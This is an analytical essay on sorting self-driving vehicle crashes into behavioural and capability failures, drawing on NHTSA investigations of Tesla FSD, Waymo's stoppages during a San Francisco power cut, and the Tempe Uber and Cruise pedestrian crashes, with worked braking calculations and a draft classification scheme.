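In one crash, the car ahead stopped at a corner. The planner braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the planner considered only vehicles within a narrow angle in front. A wider angle would have prevented the crash but could have made the planner drive worse elsewhere, so avoiding the crash in a replay is not enough to make a setting acceptable.

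A two-second rewind may also be too short when the failure was in the choice of speed. At 30 mph, a car travels 27 metres in that time. If the child steps out 12 metres ahead and the car never brakes, the car in the replay has 15 metres to slow to 20 mph before she appears, which takes fairly firm braking.

The risk of starting too late is clearest in *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a method for finding the cause of a crash in a driving system built from separate modules. It rebuilds the crash in a simulator and changes the surroundings just enough to prevent it, which identifies the object that triggered the crash. It then compares the messages between modules in the crash and in the safe run to find the module that deviated first, and alters that module's settings until the crash no longer happens. In tests on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, it found a responsible setting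 for ten of the types.

To keep the search from preventing every crash by simply stopping the car, Feng and colleagues require the car to drive as it originally did until shortly before the accident. This rule makes sense for finding a bad setting, but it leaves the approach speed unchanged. Applied to the van collision, the method would never test a slower approach, so it could not find the actual cause.

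Seyam and colleagues ran an experiment that works like the acceptable-policy replay, but for a whole benchmark. They froze perception in two end-to-end planners and retrained only the planning part of each on 50 generated scenes mixed with ordinary driving. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent, and the other planner's fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent. (The 37.5 per cent differs from the 29 per cent above because the benchmark weights its categories.) Both planners therefore drove much more safely with the same perception, which is better evidence of a planning problem than the detection count, although it does not identify the cause of any particular crash.

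### A pedestrian at 12 metres

Some arithmetic shows how the two replays work. A pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car that brakes at 7 m/s². The standard allows 20 mph at this spot, and a well-functioning system starts to brake after 0.3 seconds. All these values are illustrative. With v as the speed in metres per second and t as the delay in seconds, the car needs

stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2 × 7)

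and four combinations of speed and delay give these results:

| | Brakes after 0.3 s | Brakes after 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| **20 mph** | Stops in 8.4 m | Hits her at about 14 mph: capability failure |
| **30 mph** | Hits her at about 18 mph: behavioural failure | Hits her at 30 mph: mixed failure |

The car travelling at 30 mph with a 0.3-second reaction already had the specified reaction time, so the ideal-capability replay changes nothing and the car still hits her. Lowering its speed to 20 mph prevents the collision. The car travelling at 20 mph with a one-second delay had an acceptable speed, and only a faster reaction helps. The car travelling at 30 mph with a one-second delay reaches her before it begins to brake. Correcting only its speed leaves a collision at 14 mph, and correcting only its delay leaves one at 18 mph, so both need fixing.

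These verdicts do not depend much on the 0.3-second delay. At 30 mph the braking distance is 12.8 metres, so the car would hit her even with no delay. At 20 mph it can stop in time with a delay of up to about 0.7 seconds. Harder braking would not prevent the collision at 30 mph either, because at 9 m/s² and a 0.3-second delay the car still needs 14 metres to stop.

However, these verdicts depend heavily on the standard. If the standard allows 30 mph at this spot, the quick-reacting car at 30 mph met it and reacted as well as it could, so its collision counts as unavoidable rather than as a behavioural failure. The slow-reacting car at 30 mph no longer has a behavioural failure either. Its delay did not cause the collision, but raised the impact speed from 18 to 30 mph.

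If the standard is 25 mph, the quick-reacting car exceeded it by travelling at 30 mph, but a car at 25 mph would still have hit the pedestrian at about 4 mph. Under a strict yes-or-no test, the policy made no difference to whether she was hit, even though it accounts for most of the impact speed. The investigator should therefore record how bad the harm would have been in each replay, as well as whether it would have happened.

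A crash can also be mixed when correcting either the behaviour or the capability would have prevented it. At 24 mph with a delay of 0.6 seconds, the car hits her at about 14 mph. Slowing to 20 mph prevents the collision, and so does cutting the delay to 0.3 seconds.

The table also applies only if the one-second delay arose in perception or control. If the pedestrian was on the object list after 0.2 seconds and the planner then waited 0.8 seconds before braking, the delay came from the policy, and the failure of the car at 20 mph is behavioural instead.

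### Should the policy have allowed for weak sensors?

One could argue that a policy should allow for its own sensors' limits, just as a good driver with poor eyesight drives more slowly at night. Many capability failures would then be behavioural too. In the example, a car that always takes a full second to react can still stop within 12 metres if it travels at 17 mph. On this view, 20 mph was too fast for that car, even if a better one could have driven safely at that speed. Liu and colleagues' definition of behavioural safety partly supports this view, because it counts a vehicle's exposing itself to danger as a behavioural matter, but only when the system is functionally sufficient.

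The objection is right about limits that the developer knew or should have measured. If testing had shown that the system routinely takes a second to recognise pedestrians at dusk, a policy of driving at 20 mph past parked vans at dusk does not allow for a known delay. The failure is then a mixture of behaviour and capability, and the developer could make the vehicle slow down at dusk before the perception team reduces the delay.

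But this argument cannot apply to every limit. A slow enough car avoids nearly every collision, so nearly every crash would count as a failure to drive slowly, and the capability category would be almost empty. Suppose instead that the system normally reacts in 0.3 seconds but took a full second because of an odd reflection, and gave no sign of trouble. No reasonable policy would have slowed the car for that, so the failure is one of capability. Failing to allow for a limit is behavioural if the limit was foreseeable in those conditions or detectable at the time, for example through low confidence scores, and otherwise the failure is one of capability. Developers' test records are the main evidence. This distinction is an inference from the definitions, and people can reasonably disagree about how much a developer should have foreseen.

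### What the logs leave out

Logs record what engineers chose to save, which may not be what the planner (the software that chooses the vehicle's path) used. A logged object list may leave out a faint detection that the software discarded, or include a detection that reached the planner too late. The investigator therefore needs to establish what information was available to the planner and whether it affected the choice of path.

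Replay can partly answer the second point. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) challenges judging an object's relevance by a network's attention, meaning the weight the network gives the object internally. It proposes instead removing objects from a simulated scene one at a time and measuring how the driving changes. If a car slows when a van is present but not when the van is removed, the van affected its speed. If the speed is the same either way, the van had no effect on it, but the result does not show whether the system missed the van or registered it and carried on.

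An investigator who can query a car's decision logic directly can use counterfactual questions to test the decision itself, which is more precise than guessing at it from the log. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) describes a simulated crash in which a car's sensors had correctly identified a pedestrian walking against the signal, and uses these questions to find out under what conditions the car would have acted differently.

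Even a complete log can leave it unclear whether a failure lay in behaviour or capability. In one accident that Feng and colleagues describe, a car stopped abruptly inside a roundabout because a red truck looked a little like a red light. The car's neural network put the probability that it should brake at around 0.2, and the software braked at anything above 0.1. Their method traced the accident to the perception module, and specifically to that threshold. Mistaking a truck for a light is a capability failure, but setting the probability that triggers an emergency stop is arguably a policy choice, which an investigator would miss by assigning causes by module name.

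Access to crash data is often the bigger obstacle. Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents partly because companies usually treat this data as proprietary. Without it, an investigator can still report that the driving fell short but should leave the cause undetermined.

### Networks with no boundary between seeing and deciding

An end-to-end network may keep no object list, so it is fair to ask what it means to say that it "saw" the obstacle and "decided" badly. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) answered this fairly directly in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. They examined Alpamayo-1.5 without retraining it. The model takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning in words, and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

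Cercola and colleagues test separately whether the network's visual data contain the hazard, whether its path generator can produce a safe stop, and whether adding or moving the hazard changes the path. If the data contain the hazard and the path generator can produce a safe stop, but the hazard has too little influence on the path, they call the failure a "perception–action binding gap".

One study used pairs of simulated scenes with the same site, rendering, camera views and recent motion, differing only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane 8 to 30 metres ahead. With the obstacle present, 58.1 per cent of the generated paths ran into the space it occupied, rising to 65.0 per cent at a second set of sites. Yet a simple classifier that read the network's visual data could tell scenes with an obstacle from empty ones, scoring 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. At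 8 metres, most of the paths braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

The planned distance depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. On 120 recorded clips, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed the distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The written reasoning had little effect. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

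A single plan might not matter if the model corrects itself as it gets closer, so Cercola and colleagues also had it drive through simulations rebuilt from real recordings. In 24 of these, a car ahead stopped and the model could avoid hitting it only by braking. The model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with its normal drive and hit the stopped car in 13 of them. In another test, a stationary vehicle was placed in the lane. At the points where the model went wrong, gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop, so an acceptable action was physically possible.

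To test whether the model could produce a stop at all, they added a mathematical penalty during path generation that pushed the path to end short of the obstacle. When the penalty used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent at the first set of sites and from 65.0 to 6.0 per cent at the second. Collisions fell from 13 to none. At the first set of sites, every remaining failure was at 8 metres, where some obstacles left no room to stop.

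The study therefore rules out two simple explanations, that the obstacle was missing from the network's data and that the network could not generate a stop. This is good evidence of a behavioural failure wherever the car had room to stop, and it shows that the distinction between behaviour and capability can be tested even in a system without separate modules.

The separation is not complete, though. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not use the obstacle information even when a classifier can find it in the network's data. The later stages might be unable to read the information in that form, which could be called a capability failure. The penalty is also not a clean acceptable-policy replay, because it supplies the obstacle's exact position as well as a reason to stop, and so improves both perception and policy.

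The researchers came closer to a clean test by estimating the position from the network's own visual data. The best version cut the failures at the second set of sites from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent. But the researchers had to train the estimators to do this, and the estimators became unreliable in the other simulator. After retraining there, the estimators still distinguished a vehicle from an empty road more readily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. If the network itself has trouble detecting that a vehicle has stopped, part of the failure is one of capability.

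All the hazards were synthetic, and the method requires access to the network and a set of matched scenes. It shows how a model tends to fail, which an investigator can use as background for a particular crash but not as proof of its cause.

Other networks seem to fail differently. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used similar classifiers to find out what two driving models, one trained on human driving and one trained by reinforcement learning, predict about nearby vehicles. In simulated collisions, the models' internal signal for the area around the colliding vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the collision. Jeon and colleagues call these planning failures, but a late prediction is a capability failure in the sense used here.

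They then altered each model's internal prediction for another vehicle and checked whether the car's own plan changed. It changed in 36 of 59 cases for the model trained on human driving, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model, and 40 of 64 for a third model, which predicts traffic. In most of these cases the researchers planted a false conflict to see whether the plan would adapt, and they corrected a real mistake in only 34 of the 181. They also inferred the plan from inside the network and did not let the car drive it. Even so, these models' plans often responded to their predictions about other vehicles, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 mostly continued at its previous speed. A finding about one end-to-end model may therefore be wrong for another, so an investigator has to test the network that was driving the car when it crashed.

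## Sorting behavioural failures into kinds

Running a red light and stopping in a junction can both be behavioural failures, but they need nearly opposite repairs, and searching fleet records for one will not find the other. Investigators therefore need a more specific label than "behavioural". The table below gives a working list of six kinds, which draws on incident reports and earlier schemes but is not part of any standard.

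An analyst can assign a kind from video alone, but the label stays provisional until the evidence shows that the failure was behavioural.

| Kind | Test for membership | Easiest to confuse with |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a traffic rule | The car broke a specific rule that the analyst can name | Too little margin, which applies if the car breached only the general duty to take care |
| Too little margin | The car obeyed every specific rule but left less time or space than the chosen standard requires | Misjudging or forcing others, which applies if there would have been a collision had the others carried on as they were entitled to |
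| Misjudging or forcing others | The manoeuvre was safe only if a road user the car had detected braked, waited or moved aside | Breaking a traffic rule, since pushing in often breaks a priority rule too (use both labels) |
| Excessive caution or obstruction | The car stopped, slowed or waited where a good driver would have gone on or moved aside, and this blocked or endangered others | Wrong fallback, which applies if the car stopped because of a fault, a lost connection or a collision |
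| Wrong fallback or wrong action after a collision | Something had already gone wrong, and the car's response was worse than another one open to it | Unsuitable conditions, which applies if the road or weather had changed and the car had not |
| Entering or staying in unsuitable conditions | The car had evidence that it should not be there at all | Too little margin, which applies if slowing down would have been enough |

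### Breaking a traffic rule

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). Unlike an ADS, FSD relies on a supervising driver, so the agency wants to know in particular whether the driver has time to step in when the car does something unexpected.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, describes two main patterns. In the first, the car enters a junction against a red light. The agency had 18 complaints about this, one media report, and six crash reports that Tesla had filed under a federal order. In all six crashes the car collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes injured someone. In the second pattern, the car moves into a lane for oncoming traffic or tries to turn the wrong way into a road. The agency had another 18 complaints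 about this, two crash reports and two media reports. A smaller group of reports describes cars that went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane for through traffic.

All of these incidents fit the label of breaking a traffic rule, but it is much less clear that they were behavioural failures. A car that misreads a red light as green has a capability failure, and some complaints alleged that FSD had not detected or displayed the signal correctly. In at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have stopped fully and then set off on red. This suggests that it had detected the junction, but it may no longer have read the light as red when it moved. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action. A map error, or a signal that is hard to read from one approach, would explain that cluster just as well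 as a bad driving policy would.

In December 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that could settle the question. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requests a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline must show what the system perceived, whether that perception was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and how the system planned to move. By then the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44 in October. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave the company until 17 April to finish the part about crashes.

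In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* listed this investigation separately from an older one into FSD and poor visibility. It reported an upgrade only for the older one. Unless the crash timelines become public, an outside analyst should label these incidents as rule-breaking and record the cause as undetermined.

Driverless cars have drawn similar complaints. Waymo's robotaxis have illegally passed stopped school buses, and a petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis, which do use an ADS, speed through active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence is three videos. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).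 Although video can establish a car's speed, it can't show whether the car had recognised that the school zone was active.

### Thin margins and reliance on others

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Reed, 2022), a study for Britain's Department for Transport, gives an example of driving with too little margin. An automated vehicle overtakes a slow cyclist too closely for safety or comfort, but neither takes avoiding action.

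In a recorded case from 2025, a Waymo accelerated as soon as a man on a crosswalk had cleared its front. He was safe as long as he kept walking, so the problem was that the car left him too little margin. The Waymo that set off out of turn at a four-way stop belongs under "forcing others", because it relied on the crossing drivers to yield. It probably broke a priority rule too, and should get both labels.

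The van collision is a case of too little margin. "Reliance on others" is a more useful label if it covers only road users the car had detected. If it also covered the assumption that nobody unseen would step out, nearly every thin margin would count.

Misjudging others is the kind that most often turns out to be a capability failure. Reed lists misjudging someone's future movement as an error of perception, and points out that such errors may lead to what looks like a bad decision. In his example, a vehicle pulls out of a side road after misjudging how fast the cross traffic is approaching. If the software had estimated the speed correctly and pulled out anyway, leaving the other driver to brake, the failure would be behavioural, though it would look the same on video.

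### Stopping where others need to pass

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Videos on social media showed Waymo cars stopping abruptly with hazard lights blinking and failing to cross junctions. Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped in the middle of a junction and forced drivers to swerve around them.

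Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car occasionally requested confirmation before going, a precaution from the company's early deployment. With so many signals out at once, requests arrived faster than they were answered, and the delays added to the congestion.

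A small shortfall in staff can cause long waits. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive. The queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 12 minutes. Asking for confirmation may be sensible for any one car, but the policy did not allow for most of the fleet meeting dark signals on the same evening. Where the car waits also matters, because a car at the stop line delays the people behind it, while one inside the junction also forces other drivers to steer around it.

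Waymo paused the service, instructed its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves. It also began giving the fleet more information about regional power cuts so that the cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the obstruction, but if a car requests help less often, there are also fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could get in the way of emergency crews after an earthquake or a fire. That is a reason to take the stoppages seriously, but it is not evidence that a stalled robotaxi has blocked an ambulance.

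Needless stops can also hurt passengers. Reed recounts that in 2019 an automated shuttle on trial in Utah made an unnecessary emergency stop and threw a passenger to the ground, bruising and cutting their face. If the shuttle's sensors falsely detected an obstacle, the stop was a capability failure. If they correctly detected a harmless object and the policy still called for full braking, it was excessive caution.

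### Bad fallbacks and roads to avoid

An investigator judges a fallback by comparing it with the other responses available at that moment, such as pulling over, stopping in the lane, or continuing slowly to a side street. The best-known wrong action after a collision happened in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it. Pulling over is usually the safe response, so the case shows why a fallback needs to depend on what has just happened.

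Entering unsuitable conditions is different, because no way of driving there would have been acceptable. Reed mentions flooded roads and sinkholes, where the vehicle or its operator may have to abort the trip. One possible case happened just before midnight on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California. A Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 that police had marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, nobody had independently confirmed this.

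Even if FSD was driving, the crash is a behavioural failure only if the system had registered the closure. NHTSA's older investigation of FSD, opened in October 2024, covers the same distinction for poor visibility by assessing both whether the system can detect reduced visibility and whether it can respond appropriately. If a car detects that glare has blinded its cameras and carries on at full speed, that is a behavioural failure, and its kind depends on whether slowing down would have been enough.

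### Five further dimensions

Two failures of the same kind can differ greatly in how dangerous they are and how they begin. Favarò and colleagues describe behavioural hazards along five dimensions, which an analyst can also record for a failure of any of the six kinds. Waymo designed the dimensions to sort the acceptance criteria in its safety case and check those criteria for gaps, so using them to code incidents is an adaptation.

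**Severity potential** is how bad the consequences could have been. For injuries, Waymo uses a medical scale from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Researchers estimate the likely score from features of the collision, such as the sudden change in speed, and of the person, such as age. Severity potential is a steadier measure than the outcome, which can depend on how somebody else reacted. For example, under Reed's seven event types, passing a cyclist too closely is a "proximity conflict" if she doesn't react and a "near-collision" if she has to swerve hard, even though the car drove the same way.

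**Role** is whether the vehicle initiated the conflict or responded to it. A conflict is a situation that leads to a crash, an evasive manoeuvre or unsafe closeness between road users. Waymo defines the initiator as the road user who first does something surprising that another must act on to avoid a conflict, and the responder as the one who must act. Role is separate from legal fault, and no standard had settled these definitions when Favarò and colleagues wrote. In the van collision, the child initiated the conflict by stepping out and the car was the responder, but the car's approach speed was still a behavioural failure.

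**Behavioural capability** has three values: complying with the rules, avoiding conflicts, and avoiding collisions once a conflict has begun. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with capability failures. Compliance applies throughout, including after a collision. The car that passed the van failed to avoid a conflict, whereas one that approached slowly and then braked too late would have failed to avoid a collision.

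**Functional state** is whether the system was working normally or in a degraded condition, for example after a sensor fault. Favarò and colleagues call the normal state "nominal", but draft UN documents use that word for routine traffic situations, so "normal" is less likely to be misread in a record.

**Level of aggregation** is whether a finding concerns a single event or a rate across many events. Waymo uses both, because a good overall rate can hide unacceptable driving in one type of situation.

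Favarò and colleagues apply the dimensions to one of Waymo's test programmes, which compares the company's software with a model of an attentive human. The programme tests collision avoidance in the responder's role, with the system working normally, and its results are assessed in aggregate. A car that reacted very well but kept creating conflicts could still do well in this programme. Waymo says other methods cover the remaining combinations.

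### A model record

The table codes one of the power-cut stoppages. The last column matters as much as the coding because it shows the next analyst what evidence would change an entry.

| Entry | Coding | Basis and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A Waymo stopped inside a junction during the power cut, and other drivers swerved around it | Social media videos that Fortune described; exact place and time unknown |
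| Kind | Obstruction, possibly also wrong fallback | Wrong fallback applies if the car had lost its connection |
| Severity potential | Low to moderate | A judgement, since the speed of the swerving cars is unknown |
| Role | Initiator | The others had to act on its stop, but in gridlock the stop may have surprised nobody |
| Behavioural capability | Conflict avoidance, and probably rule compliance | Depends on the local rule about stopping in junctions |
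| Functional state | Normal, with low confidence | Waymo describes delayed replies to its cars; Axios reports that mobile networks failed too |
| Level of aggregation | Single event | The pattern across the fleet needs its own record |
| Cause | Probably behavioural | The car could have waited at the stop line, unless something changed after it entered |
| Main alternative | Capability failure: the car could not interpret the dark signal | The 7,000 successful crossings make a general inability unlikely, but do not rule it out for this car |

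The most important doubt concerns the car's functional state. If logs showed that it had lost its connection, the main label would change from obstruction to wrong fallback. Quicker answers from staff don't help a car that can't receive them, so the repair would instead be a better rule for what to do when contact fails.

A record for the whole fleet would have "aggregate" in the seventh row and should include a rate. Waymo published how many dark signals its cars crossed but not how many times they stopped, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

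The entry for the main alternative is based on the counter-argument column in the tables of Waymo's safety case. Favarò and colleagues added that column to limit confirmation bias, and writers must use it to name the alternatives and explain why they rejected them. An analyst who has to do the same is less likely to settle on the first label that fits.

### Making the labels reliable

A scheme that allows only one label per incident makes counting easy but discards information. In its Tesla investigation, NHTSA sorted crash reports into groups of six, two and four, which add up to 12, but it cites only 11 reports. NHTSA warns that the counts do not add up to a total because some complaints allege more than one failure. It is better to allow several labels and mark one as the main one. A practical rule is to choose the earliest departure from the standard, because analysts can usually see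 the order of events on video, whereas deciding which failure mattered most may take a replay.

Each incident also needs a single record, however many people reported it. In its December letter, NHTSA tells Tesla to count every report separately, so a crash that led to both a customer complaint and a field report appears in three categories. This helps the agency find everything Tesla knows, but counting those entries would overstate the number of crashes.

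Reliability also depends on whether two analysts would give the same incident the same label. The usual check is to have them code the same cases independently and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each label 90 of 100 incidents as obstruction, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If they had assigned the label at random at that rate, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the scheme allows several labels per incident, the analysts can treat each label as a yes-or-no question and calculate kappa for it separately.

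These six kinds are not a published scheme, and no study has measured how consistently analysts apply them. Favarò and colleagues report no measure of agreement for their five dimensions either. Analysts are likely to disagree on the role entry, because "surprising" depends on what they expect from traffic. They are also likely to disagree on severity potential unless they decide in advance how to estimate it. A trial on about 50 incidents would show which tests need rewriting before anyone relies on the counts.

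Analysts should also record their uncertainty separately for each entry, since one overall confidence score would hide which facts are in doubt. NHTSA's letter has useful categories for this. In it, the agency asks whether each violation is "confirmed or alleged" and sorts FSD's status into engaged, not engaged, suspended and unknown. A further category, "withheld", would cover facts that somebody has but will not release. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three filings about fatal crashes that report the system as engaged but contain redactions that limit what the public can learn.

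A record of the Fairfield crash would list the car's entry into the closed road as confirmed by police video, FSD as "engaged, according to the driver", and the cause as undetermined. If the car's logs later show that FSD was off, the analyst can remove the crash from the count of possible FSD failures without reassessing how the car moved.

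## Three investigated crashes, classified step by step

Investigators have published findings on three crashes in which a self-driving vehicle hit a pedestrian, and the six decision questions lead to a different verdict for each. The Tempe crash has the fullest evidence, because a federal agency published the car's own data, timed to a tenth of a second. The evidence on the San Francisco crash comes mainly from a consultancy that the company hired. The verdict on the Santa Monica crash is provisional because the federal investigations are still open.

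### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with an experimental Uber ADS killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the system's data. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

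| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and travelling along the left lane |
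| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

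Before the alarm, the car slowed slightly for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the pedestrian.

Two design choices explain the wrong predictions. The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But it discarded the record of movement whenever the class changed, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. The software also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It never classified her as a pedestrian, but if it had done so consistently, it could still have predicted the crossing from her movement.

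The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. It did not alert her when that second began. After the second ended, it braked to its limit only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

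The first four decision questions are fairly easy to answer. The driving fell short of any standard. The pedestrian was crossing where Arizona law required her to yield, and she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, but the law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians. No part had departed from its specification, since the NTSB found no mechanical defect and the system reported no sensor or system failure. The system detected an object on the road from 350 feet away but did not identify it as a person.

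Stopping was also physically possible. Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection. This estimate is cautious because braking also delays the car's arrival. Based on the recorded speeds, the Volvo was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the system identified an emergency, and it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph at 0.92 g.

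In a replay with ideal perception and prediction, the system would have recognised a pedestrian several seconds away, predicted that she would cross and slowed down without any emergency. Uber ran a similar simulation with its September 2018 software, which identified her 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the crash. Uber had also changed its emergency rules after the crash, but those changes would hardly have mattered when the car braked that early.

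The other replay keeps the flawed perception and improves the policy. Rough calculations from the recorded speeds show what different braking rules would have done once the system declared an emergency:

| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| Wait a second, as designed | 39 mph |
| Brake at once within the system's limits (7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³) | 35 mph |
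| The same, but building at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash | 23 mph |
| Brake at once at 9 m/s² with no build-up | Stops just short of her |

Removing the one-second delay alone would have lowered the impact speed by only about 4 mph, because the system also tightly limited how quickly braking could build. Changing that limit as well would have lowered the speed much more. The last row is slightly too favourable, since real brakes take a moment to build force, but it shows that the system's own rules prevented it from using braking that the car and the road could provide.

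Under an acceptable policy, the car would not have waited that long anyway. By 3.8 seconds before impact, the system had tracked an object in the road for nearly two seconds without settling on what it was. If the car had begun braking gently then, at 2 m/s², it would have reached the crossing point almost a second later than it did, at about 24 mph. The pedestrian would have been more than a metre further across, and the car would have had more time to brake harder.

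So this was a mixed failure, and correcting either part would probably have been enough. The capability part is more certain, since better recognition and prediction would have prevented the emergency. The behavioural part is how the policy treated an object it could not identify, and that it did not brake hard when braking would only soften an impact.

One could fairly argue that Tempe was only a capability failure. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner received no prediction that anything would enter the car's lane, and a car that slowed for every uncertain object would be a hazard. Uber had introduced the braking delay because it worried about false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving autonomously, and in 25 of those another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say why these rear-end collisions happened, but such a record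 would make any developer wary of needless braking. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

This argument is unpersuasive because Uber could have foreseen the limitation. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, operators told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers during tests, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber's policy should therefore have allowed for the limitation.

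The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, rather than a failure of perception or policy. She was streaming a television show on the phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again only about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

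That finding is compatible with calling the vehicle's failure mixed, because the decision questions concern the driving system, not the operator who was there to catch its failures. Her role does affect how one judges the policy of holding back the brakes, which was defensible only if a person was ready to use them. The system sounded no alarm until a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to act.

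### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned an investigation, and the published report has two parts. According to Koopman (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a redacted technical root-cause analysis, while the law firm Quinn Emanuel focused on regulatory compliance and on who knew and said what. An investigator can use Exponent's account to separate the first impact, how the system interpreted it, and the decision to move. Each should be judged on its own, because the car could have done one well and another badly.

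Perception was working before the first impact. Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The other vehicle was one car length ahead of the robotaxi when it hit her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent concluded the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Its sensors registered that the other car had hit her, and it slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her itself. A car travelling at, say, 20 mph covers a five-metre car length in just over half a second, so the robotaxi could do very little by then.

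On that account, the first impact was unavoidable and not a failure of the robotaxi. The opposite view depends on what the robotaxi did earlier, while it was tracking a pedestrian in the road and another car was driving towards her. A careful driver who sees that in the next lane may well slow down, even without expecting her to be thrown sideways. If the robotaxi had room to slow then and did not, its approach was a behavioural failure of the "too little margin" kind. To decide, an investigator would need a replay that begins when the woman first became a visible hazard.

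The system's reading of the collision is easier to classify. Exponent found that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location, Fox Business reports. According to Cruise's November 2023 recall filing, the software mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. According to the published accounts, Exponent did not attribute these errors to a broken sensor, so they are capability failures.

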